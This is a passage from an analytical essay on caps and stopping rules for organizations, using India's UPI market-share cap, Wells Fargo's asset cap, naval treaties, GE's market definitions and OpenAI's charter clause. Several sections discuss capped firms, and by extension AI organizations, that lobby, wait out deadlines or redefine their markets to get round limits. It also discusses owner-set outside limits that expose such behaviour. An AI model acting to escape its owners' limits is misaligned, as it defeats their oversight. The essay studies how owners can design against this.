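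This is optimistic, because existing users usually make more payments over time. If PhonePe's users made 10 percent more payments each year, it would need more than three and a half years. The fintech founder Deepak Abbot, quoted by Fintech News Singapore, points out that about 100 million of UPI's 360 to 375 million users made 65 percent of the payments. Most of these heavy users have presumably settled on an app already, so a halt on new sign-ups wouldn't affect them.

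None of this has yet applied to the two apps above the cap. NPCI first gave them until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to December 31, 2026. On November 30, 2026, Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) reported that a third, probably shorter, postponement was likely, but that NPCI had not yet decided. A source told the newspaper that the decision would have been easier if a planned fee on merchants had come into force. Smaller apps could have spent the income from the fee on attracting customers. In October, VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) had reported that NPCI was delaying a fee on large payments until after Diwali in November. The fee was still not in force at the end of November.

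Meanwhile the two leaders have lost share and kept growing. The transaction counts in this table are estimates, which apply the October shares to the UPI totals for December 2024 and September 2026:

| App | Share, October 2024 | Share, October 2026 | Monthly transactions, late 2024 | Monthly transactions, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | 8.0 billion | 10.9 billion |
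| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | 6.3 billion | 7.7 billion |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% | 2.5 billion | 5.5 billion |

PhonePe handled about 36 percent more payments at the end of this period than at the start, and Google Pay about 23 percent more. It is unclear whether the cap contributed to their falling shares. They may have held back on promotions because a deadline was coming, or smaller apps may have improved. NPCI has never enforced the halt on either company, so the Indian case is better evidence of how hard it is to impose a cap on a firm already above it than of what the cap does.

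PhonePe's managers object to the cap. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told a Business Standard conference that 600 million Indians had yet to join UPI and that nothing prevented a competitor from going after them. Its chief technology officer, Rahul Chari, argued that the risk of depending on one app was solved, since customers could easily switch to another. Chari may be right, but his argument also weakens the case against the cap, because if the apps are interchangeable, a new customer whom PhonePe has to turn away loses very little.

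### A fixed ceiling in dollars

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. This was punishment for a scandal in which employees had opened accounts that customers never asked for. The limit was 1.95 trillion dollars of total assets, meaning everything the company owns, mainly loans and securities (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). The Federal Reserve averaged total assets over two quarters so that a brief spike would not count as a breach.

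A cap on total assets is much harder to get around than a cap on mergers. New loans add to a bank's assets, and so do new deposits, because the bank has to put the customer's money somewhere. A bank at its ceiling may therefore have to turn away depositors, who can go to a bank without a cap.

The cap held for more than seven years, and nothing suggests that the company stopped wanting to grow. When the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, the bank's shares surged, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). The bank marked the day with a special award for its employees (Wells Fargo, 2025). A few months later its assets passed $2 trillion for the first time. It is still much smaller than the leader, JPMorgan. In March 2026 its main banking subsidiary had assets of $1.852 trillion, less than half of the $4.017 trillion at JPMorgan's,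 according to the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance.

The Federal Reserve was counting on the bank's wish to grow. Janet Yellen, who chaired it in 2018, said that the action would prevent Wells Fargo from expanding until it could do so safely, as the advocacy group Better Markets recalled in *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025). To have the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside party review the changes. The Federal Reserve (2025) concluded that the bank had met every condition for removal, and it ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, as the Regulatory Report noted. The bank also faced fines, lawsuits and public anger, so the cap was only one of its reasons to reform. Meeting the conditions took seven years, which suggests either that the reforms were very difficult or that the bank's wish to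 grow was weaker than the regulator had hoped.

If an organization had a satiable goal, its owner could not use a cap to make it reform, because an organization that has no use for more resources will not reform in order to be allowed more.

The Federal Reserve had to make an exception to the cap within about two years. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the government was relying on banks to pass emergency loans to small businesses, and Wells Fargo had little room under the cap to make them. The Federal Reserve let it exceed the cap for loans under two relief programs, provided it gave the benefits from that lending to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits. Businesses got their loans, and the bank had no financial reason to ask for a bigger exception than those loans required.

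### What happens to the limit when the market moves

A share cap depends on rivals, although it looks like a fixed number. If a firm has size $x$, its rivals together have size $R$, and the cap is a fraction $c$, then

$$\frac{x}{x+R} \leq c \quad \text{means} \quad x \leq \frac{c}{1-c}\,R$$

Under a 30 percent cap on market share, a firm can be at most three sevenths as big as all its rivals combined. Suppose one of the city's five delivery firms wants to grow and the other four are equal in size. The table compares the most it may deliver, in thousands of parcels, under this share cap and under a size cap that an owner sets in a normal week.

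| Week | Each rival delivers | Limit under the share cap | Limit under the size cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 171 | 171 |
| Boom | 130 | 223 | 171 |
| Slump | 60 | 103 | 171 |

In the boom, the share cap rises by about 50,000 parcels, although no one has decided that the firm should be bigger. In the slump, the cap falls, and a firm still delivering 171,000 parcels breaks the rule with a 42 percent share, without having grown. NPCI's three-month average would soften the effect of a short slump but not a long one.

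The same thing happens on a larger scale in India. UPI handled about 2 billion transactions a month when NPCI announced its 30 percent cap, so the limit for one app was about 600 million. By September 2026 the limit had risen to 7.2 billion, so an app could have increased its monthly transactions twelvefold in under six years without exceeding the cap. NPCI seems comfortable with that, since it wants UPI to grow and mainly objects to depending on two companies.

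The US limit on liabilities has changed less, and has both risen and fallen. The industry total was 20.283 trillion dollars in the Federal Reserve's *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities* (2018) and 23.695 trillion in the Federal Reserve notice for 2023–24. It then fell to about 23.2 trillion for 2025–26, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Caps Bank Mergers at 10% of $23 Trillion Debt Pile* (2025), before rising again. Each total is an average of two year-end figures, so it responds slowly to a boom or a crash.

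Wells Fargo's limit stayed at 1.95 trillion dollars for as long as the cap was in force. If it had risen in line with the industry's liabilities, it would have been about 2.28 trillion by 2023–24. US consumer prices rose by about 30 percent over the same period, so the bank's permitted size shrank in real terms. An owner who wants a size cap to stay constant in real terms should write it in physical units, such as parcels or vans, instead of dollars.

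The better cap depends on what the owner is worried about. A share cap suits an owner who fears that customers will have nowhere else to go. It does little to stop an organization from accumulating a great deal of money, computing power or influence, because in a fast-growing market the organization can do so while staying under the cap. A size cap limits all three, but it will sometimes be wrong, as it was in the pandemic. Somebody then needs the authority to adjust it, and each adjustment gives the firm a chance to argue for a higher cap.

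A share cap also gives a firm a reason to want its rivals to grow. A firm at a 30 percent cap can deliver three more parcels for every seven that its rivals add, whereas a firm that aims to have the largest share is set back by every parcel a rival delivers. The capped firm might help a small competitor, or set up a supposedly independent one. The US rules guard against the latter by counting affiliates toward the cap, and NPCI adds together all the accounts that an app runs through different banks.

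### How many firms a share cap needs

If no firm may have more than a fraction $c$ of a market, serving all the customers takes at least $1/c$ firms, rounded up. A 30 percent cap requires at least four firms, because three at the limit cover only 90 percent of customers. If there are exactly four and one fails, the other three cannot legally serve the remaining tenth. The market therefore needs at least five firms to be able to lose any one of them and still serve everyone within the cap.

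These firms also have to be big enough. UPI has dozens of apps, but if PhonePe and Google Pay each came down to 30 percent, the rest would have to go from 23 percent of transactions to 40. At the volumes of September 2026, that means about 4 billion more payments a month. This largely explains the postponements. NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) justified the first one partly by the need for other companies to reach more consumers. Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026* reported that when NPCI granted the second, it also lifted a limit on how many users WhatsApp's payment service could sign up. That limit had held back one of the companies that might have taken customers from the leaders.

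A regulator in this position partly depends on the firm it wants to restrain. The larger the firm, the more people a strict cap would inconvenience, and the stronger the case for waiting another two years. An owner can avoid this problem by setting the cap before any organization is near it. NPCI could not do this in 2020, because some firms were already above the cap and its rule had to make allowances for them.

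### A cap on the firm and a cap in its goal

Suppose a delivery firm makes 50 cents on each parcel and could find customers for 150,000 parcels a week, but the city caps it at 110,000. The firm obeys, but the other 40,000 parcels would be worth $20,000 a week to it, or just over a million dollars a year. Economists call the value of loosening a limit by one unit its shadow price, which here is 50 cents a parcel. So it makes sense for the firm to spend up to a million dollars a year on getting the cap removed.

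Firms lobby against caps. The Riegle-Neal Act lets each state change or abolish its own 30 percent limit. Only Michigan and Utah abolished theirs in the first few years, but more than 15 states did over a later ten-year period, often at the urging of bank lobbyists, according to ILSR. ILSR campaigns for local businesses and against concentrated corporate power, so it has an interest in emphasizing the lobbying, but the number of repeals is public record. In India, payment companies complained as soon as NPCI announced its cap, and Business Standard reported their warning that it could affect millions of people who used UPI every day.

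Waiting can work just as well. A payment app that did nothing to reduce its share in 2021 is still signing up customers today, while one that had cut back to comply would have lost them to competitors. After two postponements, a firm could reasonably doubt the next deadline too.

A firm can also grow where the cap doesn't apply. NPCI's limit covers only the payer's side of a transaction, so an app above 30 percent can still sign up any number of shops to receive money. A bank whose assets are capped can still earn fees for advising on mergers or managing other people's investments, which need relatively little on its own balance sheet. The delivery firm could open warehouses. It could also argue that bicycle couriers and the post office belong in its market, since counting them would lower its share even if its business stayed the same.

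An owner can remove the reason for all of this by writing the cap into the goal. If the goal is $\min(X, 110)$, with $X$ in thousands of parcels a week, parcels beyond 110,000 a week are worth nothing to the firm. Neither is a looser legal limit, so the firm has no reason to pay lobbyists for one.

However, a cap in the firm's instructions makes its goal satiable only if it limits whatever the firm is trying to increase. "Earn as much as you can, but never deliver more than 110,000 parcels" works like the city's rule, because the firm still wants more money and will look for it by running warehouses, raising prices or redefining "parcel". The owner of a firm that pursues profit has to cap the profit itself.

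A second difficulty arises if the payoff is a bonus that the firm wants for its own sake. A firm that can deliver 150,000 parcels gets 110 points with the ceiling at 110 and 120 points with the ceiling at 120, so it has a reason to lobby its owner. The managers in Healy's study, who moved income between years to get around their bonus cap, were in this situation. Dividing by the ceiling helps. With a payoff of

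$$\frac{\min(X, K)}{K}$$

the most a firm can get is 1, whatever the ceiling $K$ is. It then gains nothing from a higher ceiling. It may prefer a lower one, which is easier to reach, so the owner should still not let the firm choose the number.

Share caps are awkward as goals. Four or more firms can all obey a legal limit of 30 percent and still serve the whole market, but at most three can reach 30 percent as a goal, since four would need 120 percent of the market. If the owners of all five delivery firms reward them for share up to 30 percent, at least two will always be short and will keep trying to take customers from the others. All five can be satisfied at once only if the ceiling is 20 percent or less. At exactly 20 percent, this requires equal shares, and any firm that pulls ahead leaves another short. At 15 percent there is some slack, but the goals give no firm a reason to serve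 the last quarter of the customers. A ceiling on the number of parcels avoids these problems, provided the city has enough parcels for every firm to reach it.

The banking limits and the Indian cap don't show what happens when a firm's own goal has a ceiling, because every firm involved was trying to grow. The case for putting the cap in the goal rests on the arithmetic above and on the assumption that the organization pursues the goal it was given. A legal cap doesn't need that assumption. The Federal Reserve, for example, could check Wells Fargo's assets in its accounts without knowing what its managers wanted.

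This is a good reason to use both a ceiling in the goal and an outside limit set well above it. Suppose the delivery firm's payoff stops rising at 110,000 parcels a week and a separate rule forbids it to deliver more than 150,000. A firm pursuing its stated goal may build some spare capacity for bad weeks, but it has no reason to regularly deliver close to 150,000. If it keeps reaching that limit or asks for a higher one, the owner learns that it is pursuing something else.

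## When can a relative target carry a stopping rule?

Rivals can all reach a relative target and stop if it lets each of them be level with the others or slightly behind. If the target requires a lead, somebody is always short of it. Suppose two delivery firms deliver $x_1$ and $x_2$ thousand parcels a week, and each owner wants a lead of at least $m$:

$$x_1 - x_2 \geq m \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 - x_1 \geq m$$

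Adding the two conditions gives $0 \geq 2m$, which is false for any $m$ above zero. If both firms start at 100 and need a lead of 10, the first expands to 110, the second to 120 and the first to 130. The tenth expansion brings the second firm to 200, and the first still has to expand again. If each firm may instead be up to $m$ behind, the sum is $0 \geq -2m$, which is always true. Both can then stop whenever they are within $m$ of each other.

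The margins don't have to be equal. If the first firm needs a lead of $m_1$ and the second a lead of $m_2$, with a negative number for a firm that accepts being behind, both can stop if

$$m_1 + m_2 \leq 0$$

A firm that insists on leading by 10 can therefore stop, provided its rival is content to trail by 10 or more.

An owner can also use this condition to decide how much slack to allow for bad information. Suppose each firm is allowed to trail its rival by $m$ but overestimates the rival by $b$. Each firm then needs a real lead of $b - m$ before it believes it has done enough, so both can be sure of finding a place to stop only if $b$ is no larger than $m$. With a slack of 5 and an overestimate of 8, each firm in effect tries to lead by 3, although neither owner asked for a lead. Planners who follow McNamara's advice to assume the worst plausible case about a rival could turn a parity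 target into a race in this way.

### How many competitors can succeed at once

The table gives the largest number of competitors that can meet each target at the same time, out of 20 and assuming no ties:

| Target | Most that can meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5% |
| First or second | 2 | 10% |
| Top quartile | 5 | 25% |
| Above the median | 10 | 50% |
| Above the average | 19 | 95% |
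| At least 10 ahead of every rival | 1 | 5% |
| No more than 5 behind the best | 20 | 100% |

In a group of 20 firms, 19 can be above average only if the other one does badly enough to pull the average down. If that firm closes, the average rises and at least one of the remaining 19 is no longer above it. A rank target has a fixed number of winners, however much everyone improves. For example, some executives' pay stops rising at a given rank, such as the top quartile of a peer group. An executive who reaches that rank can stop there, but three quarters of the group still fall short.

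Luck can make even a parity target hard to meet every week. In the delivery example, each of five equally capable firms is no more than 5 behind the others' average in 81 percent of weeks. A slack of 10 raises this to 96 percent, but also lets a somewhat less capable firm meet the target.

### Ending the contest for good, or only for now

An owner can write a stopping rule that ends the contest permanently. For example, once a delivery firm has averaged no more than 5 behind its rivals for a year, its target could become whatever it delivered that year. From then on the target is absolute, and rivals' results no longer affect it.

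The alternative is a rule that makes the firm resume growing whenever the gap exceeds 5 again. Suppose the firm and its only rival both start at 100, and the rival adds 10 a year. The firm can stay at 100 for six months, but then it has to add 10 a year too. From then on it trails by 5 but grows as fast as it would have under a target of exact parity, so one rival without a stopping rule is enough to keep the others growing.

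A permanent rule is more exposed to luck. A firm whose capacity is 15 below that of its four rivals has only about a 4 percent chance of coming within 5 of their average in a given week, but an 86 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. An owner who ends the contest after one good week will probably end it too early, so the example uses a year's average. The owner also has to accept that the firm may later fall far behind, because a right to restart the contest would make the rule temporary again.

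### Battleships, then cruisers

Even after Britain met its two-power standard of 1889, it could fall short again if rivals built more ships. The standard required the Royal Navy to be at least as strong as the next two navies combined, then those of France and Russia. Parliament paid for ten battleships and dozens of smaller ships to meet it. France and Russia kept building, and by 1894 Britain was starting another large program. William Gladstone, the prime minister, opposed the increase and resigned that year. Germany then built a fleet, and by 1912 Britain had replaced the standard with a 60 percent lead over Germany in modern battleships.

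Only one country can hold a two-power standard. Suppose that of three countries, both A and B want a navy as large as the other two combined:

$$A \geq B + C \quad \text{and} \quad B \geq A + C$$

Adding these gives $0 \geq 2C$, so both can succeed only if the third country has no navy. The 60 percent lead had the same problem on a smaller scale, because Germany could not have held one at the same time.

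In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries replaced such comparisons with fixed limits on total tonnage. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
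| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The negotiators worked from ratios, but each country could comply regardless of what the others did. Britain accepted parity with the United States, and its capital ships could come to only 62.5 percent of the combined American and Japanese total.

Japan's ratio was the difficult one, because its naval planners thought they needed 70 percent of American strength and the Americans wanted to hold them to 60. When one side needs at least $r_1$ times the other's strength and the other needs $r_2$ times the first's, both can be satisfied only if $r_1 r_2 \leq 1$. Here the product is $0.7 \times (1/0.6)$, or about 1.17. Japan accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain agreed not to further fortify most of their western Pacific bases. With weaker American bases nearby, Japan could manage with fewer ships. Negotiators who face incompatible targets may therefore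 do better to change what makes a side feel it needs the margin than to haggle over the margin.

The Washington treaty stopped the race in battleships, and navies scrapped ships to comply. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many cruisers a country could build, and all five navies began building them at about the maximum size. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London in 1930 to limit their total cruiser tonnage, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

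The governments had agreed to limit certain ships, but they still wanted stronger navies. Similarly, a delivery firm with a cap on parcels may turn to warehouses if it still wants more profit.

### Who defines the market

Jack Welch, who became chief executive of General Electric in 1981, told the company's managers to make each business number one or number two in its market, and to fix, sell or close the rest. At most two firms in any market can reach this target and stop. Managers found they could reach it more easily by defining their markets narrowly. A delivery firm, for example, could become number one by counting only overnight parcels for dentists. If every firm chooses its own market, every firm can be first, and the owner can no longer learn anything from whether a firm meets the target.

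In his memoir *Jack* (2001), Welch describes learning about this from managers on a training course in the mid-1990s. He then required each business to redefine its market so that its share was below about 10 percent. In the memoir's example, the power-plant service business had counted only parts and repairs for GE's own equipment, which gave it 63 percent of a $2.7 billion market. Once it counted all power-plant maintenance, it had 10 percent of a $17 billion market. Its sales were about $1.7 billion under both definitions.

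The Indian payments regulator's 30 percent cap limits an app's share of a given market, whereas Welch's rule made a business define its market more broadly until its share was no more than 10 percent. A business that grew past 10 percent had to broaden the definition again, so its managers never reached a point where they had done enough. Welch wanted this result and credited the new definitions with faster growth. GE's revenue did rise from about 70 billion dollars in 1995 to 130 billion in 2000, although acquisitions and its finance arm contributed a great deal.

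An owner who wants the stopping rule to last should therefore write down the market and the list of rivals, and keep the organization from editing either. The owner also has to resist moving the stopping point whenever someone reaches it, as Welch did, because the organization can do little about that.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known stopping rule in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI says it fears that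 the last stage of AGI development will become a race with too little time for safety.

This stop is permanent, because there is nothing left to compete for once the other project succeeds. It also fits OpenAI's mission. OpenAI writes in the charter that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI, so in principle it doesn't matter who comes first. But the charter also commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is a relative objective, so the company is supposed to stay near the front until another project is about to win and then help it.

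Several companies could adopt this clause without contradiction, since the one in front would continue and the others would assist it. But they would have to agree on who is in front. If two companies each believe they are ahead, neither stops. Each company also judges whether its rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and has an interest in deciding that the rival isn't. The chance that a project will succeed within two years is an estimate that the competitors are best placed to make, whereas anyone could measure a battleship's tonnage.

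The clause's current status is unclear. When OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) required the new company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the company use those principles, according to Delaware News (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the reorganization, therefore counts the promise as renewed. It adds that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

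Then, in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise. Altman, the chief executive, wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI had not withdrawn the charter and its website still carried the clause in August. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual progress report that it was still committed, and to describe what it had done to prepare.

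Critics have doubted the promise for longer than that. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made keeping the clause the top safety demand during negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According to the New Yorker's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei responded by reading it aloud. Amodei later co-founded and now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, such a veto would matter, because an investor who paid for a share of OpenAI's profits has little reason to let the company hand its work to a rival.

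*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues more broadly that leading AI companies put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. OpenAI's recent language is also more favorable to competition than its charter was. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes competition, from a commercial standpoint, as driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power. A company with that view could still stop when a safe rival is about to succeed, but it would find stopping harder to justify to investors and staff. To make a stop-and-assist clause credible, an owner would at least have to name an outside judge and agree the terms of assistance before anyone is close to winning.

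### Prizes for a clear win

A contest can also have a stopping rule if it pays the prize only for winning by a clear margin. Once a firm is far enough ahead, further parcels earn it nothing. Economists have studied such contests for a different reason, that they can be cheaper for whoever pays the prizes.

In *Prizes and incentives*, a 1983 paper on pay that depends on relative performance, Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that requiring the winner to lead by a set gap usually improves on a simple contest, because the owner pays the prize less often while keeping the incentive for a little extra effort the same. In the delivery example, each firm has its own noise of 5, so the difference between two equal firms has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and one of them wins by more than 10 in only 16 percent of weeks. With a required gap of 10, one more parcel is 37 percent as likely to decide the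 prize as it is without a gap. The owner can make up for this with a prize 2.7 times as large and still pay out only 43 percent as much on average.

This requires performance that outsiders can check, since otherwise the owner could save the prize by claiming that nobody had won by enough. Imhof and Kräkel, in *Tournaments with Gaps*, consider contests in which outsiders can't check. Their owner commits to paying out a fixed total, and the two contestants split it equally if neither wins by the gap $\gamma$. In equilibrium, with equal contestants, effort $e$ satisfies

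$$[u(w_H) - u(w_L)]\, g(\gamma) = \frac{c'(e)}{h'(e)}$$

where $w_H$ and $w_L$ are the winner's and loser's prizes, $u$ is the value a contestant places on money, $c$ is the cost of effort and $h$ is the output that effort produces. The function $g$ gives the likelihood of each possible difference in luck. It is highest at zero, so for given prizes a gap always weakens incentives.

Imhof and Kräkel find that a gap can still benefit the owner when contestants dislike risk. Such contestants prefer equal shares to an even chance of winning or losing, so they will still take part if the owner lowers the loser's prize. If the law or the contract forbids negative prizes, this advantage disappears and the best gap is zero. Whether an AI organization dislikes risk in this sense depends on how its designers wrote its goal.

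Neither result makes the gap a good stopping rule. The next table compares three contests between two firms, using the delivery numbers and the same top prize. It shows how much one more parcel raises a firm's expected payoff, as a percentage of what an extra parcel adds when the firms are level in a simple contest. In the second contest, the firms split the prize if neither wins by 10, and each values half the prize half as much as the whole prize.

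| Prize goes to | Firm 10 behind | Level | Firm 10 ahead | Firm 20 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever delivers more | 37% | 100% | 37% | 2% |
| Whoever wins by more than 10 | 51% | 37% | 51% | 18% |
| Each firm no more than 10 behind | 100% | 37% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Requiring a gap reduces the pressure on level firms, but it gives a leader more reason to expand than the simple contest does. A lead of 10 would be fairly comfortable if any win counted, but with the gap it is where a small improvement is most likely to decide the prize. The third contest pays each firm the full prize for keeping up, which puts most of the pressure on the firm that is behind. It costs the owner more because both firms can win.

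### Whether leaders slow down

Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez (2009), in *Relative Performance Compensation, Contests, and Dynamic Incentives*, studied sales contests organized by a commodities company. Participants in winning positions reduced their effort as their lead grew, while those behind gave up only when they were very far from a winning position. The leaders' behavior matches the first row of the table, but those behind persisted more than we would expect from the row's symmetrical numbers.

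Contest designers usually treat this slackening as a fault to correct. *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, a theoretical paper on contests with successive rounds, concludes that contestants who reach the late rounds will ease off if the top prizes are too small. It recommends concentrating the prize money at the top, so that contestants have as much left to gain at every stage. Imhof and Kräkel (2016), in *Ex post unbalanced tournaments*, note that incentives also break down when one side is stronger from the start, and that a handicap can restore them. An owner who wants the leader to ease off can do the opposite, by keeping the top prizes flat and not handicapping a strong firm.

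The salespeople's rest was temporary, however, because a leader has a reason to work again when a rival catches up. They also eased off because selling takes effort they would rather spend on something else. An AI organization that can add agents cheaply may find even a 2 percent incentive worth pursuing, so a comfortable lead would give it a reason to stop only if its owner charged it for the computing power and vans it uses.

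## What protection against common shocks is lost, and can a bounded target keep it?

A fixed target doesn't protect a firm against common shocks, so a firm can work well and still miss the target in a bad week. An owner can restore most of the protection by adjusting the target for something no competitor controls, such as snowfall. Adjusting it for rivals' results usually removes more noise, but can restart the race the owner wanted to end.

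### How much noise a comparison removes

In the delivery example, the common shock $C$ has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of $V_C = 100$, and each firm's own noise $e_i$ has a variance of $V_e = 25$. An absolute score, the weekly result $X_i$, contains both:

$$\text{Var}(X_i) = V_C + V_e = 125$$

Subtracting the other firms' average $A_i$ removes the common shock but brings in the rivals' luck. With $n$ firms, the average luck of the other $n-1$ has a variance of $V_e/(n-1)$, so

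$$\text{Var}(X_i - A_i) = V_e + \frac{V_e}{n-1} = V_e\,\frac{n}{n-1} = 31.25$$

The comparison is therefore less noisy whenever

$$V_C > \frac{V_e}{n-1}$$

With five firms, the right-hand side is 6.25, so comparing firms helps once the common shock typically moves results by more than 2,500 parcels. In the example, it moves them by 10,000. With only two firms, the shock has to exceed 5,000, because the single rival's luck isn't averaged with that of other rivals.

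An owner can also subtract only a fraction $b$ of the rivals' average. The fraction that leaves the least noise is

$$b = \frac{V_C}{V_C + V_e/(n-1)}$$

which is 0.94 here, so subtracting the whole average is close to ideal. If the common shock had a standard deviation of only 2, subtracting the whole average would increase the variance from 29 to 31.25, but subtracting 39 percent of it would reduce the variance to 27.4. Rivals' results are always worth something as long as there is any common shock at all, though sometimes very little. (Some developers train AI models with the same subtraction, scoring each answer against the average for a group of answers.)

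Company data fit this condition. *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance* (Tice, 2024) compared companies that tie executives' pay to peers' results with similar companies that do not. Those that did performed better than the others when they faced a lot of common risk and the comparison with their chosen peers removed much of it. If a board picks unsuitable peers, the comparison mostly makes its executives' pay depend on those peers' luck.

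### Why bad weeks are the problem

Averaged over all weeks, a firm with a capacity of 100 has a 67 percent chance of meeting the fixed target of 95, but the chance in any given week depends heavily on the shock. It is 16 percent when the shock is −10 and 99.9 percent when the shock is +10. The firm's 81 percent chance of being no more than 5 behind the others' average is the same whatever the shock.

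The fixed target therefore gives the firm its strongest reason to expand during a slump. With a shock of −10, extra capacity for 10,000 parcels would raise its chance of success from 16 to 84 percent. With a shock of +10, the same capacity would add about a tenth of a percentage point. All five firms have this reason to expand at the same time. If the slump came from a lack of customers, each can expand only by taking customers from the others.

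A firm that plans ahead will expand before the slump comes. To meet the fixed target in 95 percent of weeks, it needs capacity for about 113,400 parcels. If the owner could observe the common shock and move the target by the same amount, capacity for 103,200 would be enough. Most of the spare capacity a cautious firm wants therefore protects it against shocks it did not cause.

Owners often deal with common shocks by forgiving a missed target afterward. Compensation Advisory Partners' *Tariffs and Incentive Pay* (2026) looked at 22 companies that had set performance goals before new tariffs came in, and found that 8 of them adjusted executives' payouts. The Federal Reserve similarly loosened Wells Fargo's size cap during the pandemic. Forgiveness is better than punishing a firm for a shock it didn't cause, but a firm that expects it will argue for relief whenever results are bad and won't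 mention when luck has helped. The owner can reduce these disputes by writing down an adjustment formula in advance.

### What rivals' results are good for

Under the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, a second measurement improves an incentive contract if and only if it carries additional information about what the agent did. The Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) illustrates this with burglary insurance. A customer can take precautions against a break-in, but the precautions don't affect how much the burglar takes. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, since the size of the loss gives no further information about whether the customer locked the door.

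Rivals' results pass this test because they reveal something about the common shock. If a firm delivers 90,000 parcels and its rivals average 88,000, the week was probably bad and the firm probably did its job. This inference doesn't require the firm to want to beat anyone. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1981) concludes that "Competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents is useful only for extracting information.

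When luck follows a bell curve, as in the delivery example, the group's average result contains all the information about the common shock that the individual results provide. The owner can therefore extract that information with a peer index and doesn't need a ranking.

Holmström also describes a case in which a plain threshold works perfectly. Suppose a firm's result is its effort plus a bit of luck between 0 and 1. If the owner wants an effort of 95, a firm that complies always gets between 95 and 96, so any result below 95 proves that it did less. The owner can pay a fixed amount for 95 or more and impose a large penalty below that, which a firm that complies never incurs. If there is also an unmeasured common shock of up to 10 in either direction, a firm that complied could get 90, so that result no longer proves that it did less. If the owner can measure the shock and move the threshold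 with it, a result below the threshold is again proof.

Green and Stokey (1982), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compare two extreme ways of paying agents. Under independent contracts an agent's pay depends only on its own output, and in a tournament it depends only on rank. In their model, one owner employs a group of identical agents who dislike risk. Each agent's output is an individual part, which depends on effort and luck, plus a shock that affects all agents.

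Without a common shock, independent contracts cost the owner less than a contest. Suppose an agent that produces 103 has a 60 percent chance of winning a $10,000 prize, depending on its rivals' luck. The owner could instead reward an output of 103 with a fixed sum that the agent values exactly as much as that chance. The agent would have the same reason to work, and because it dislikes risk, the fixed sum would be less than the $6,000 the owner would pay on average under the contest.

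A tournament is better than independent contracts if the common shock is large enough. Output then reveals so little about effort that the best independent contract is a flat payment, which gives no incentive, while the shock leaves the ranking unchanged. The owner of a tournament also doesn't need to know how large shocks tend to be. A tournament is also better if the group is large enough, because an agent's rank among thousands is a very accurate measure of its output net of the shock. In the limit of a large group, the owner does as well as one who can observe the shock directly.

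The last result is slightly misleading for an owner who wants firms to stop. Suppose a thousand delivery firms each have a capacity of 100. The targets "deliver 95 after correcting for the shock" and "finish in the top 84 percent" pick out almost the same firms and give each firm almost the same reason to work. Green and Stokey were comparing costs to the owner, and by that standard the two targets are interchangeable. But if every firm adds 10 to its capacity, 99.9 percent of them meet the corrected threshold, while 16 percent still fail the ranking. Unlike the threshold, the ranking never lets every firm finish, however much capacity they add.

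The model also assumes that agents dislike risk, and an AI organization may not. But a capped payoff makes even a firm that doesn't mind risk more cautious.

### Moving the threshold

An owner can keep the filter under a bound by correcting the result first and applying the cap afterward. If $I$ is an estimate of how far conditions moved everyone's results that week, the payoff is

$$\min(X_i - I,\ 95)$$

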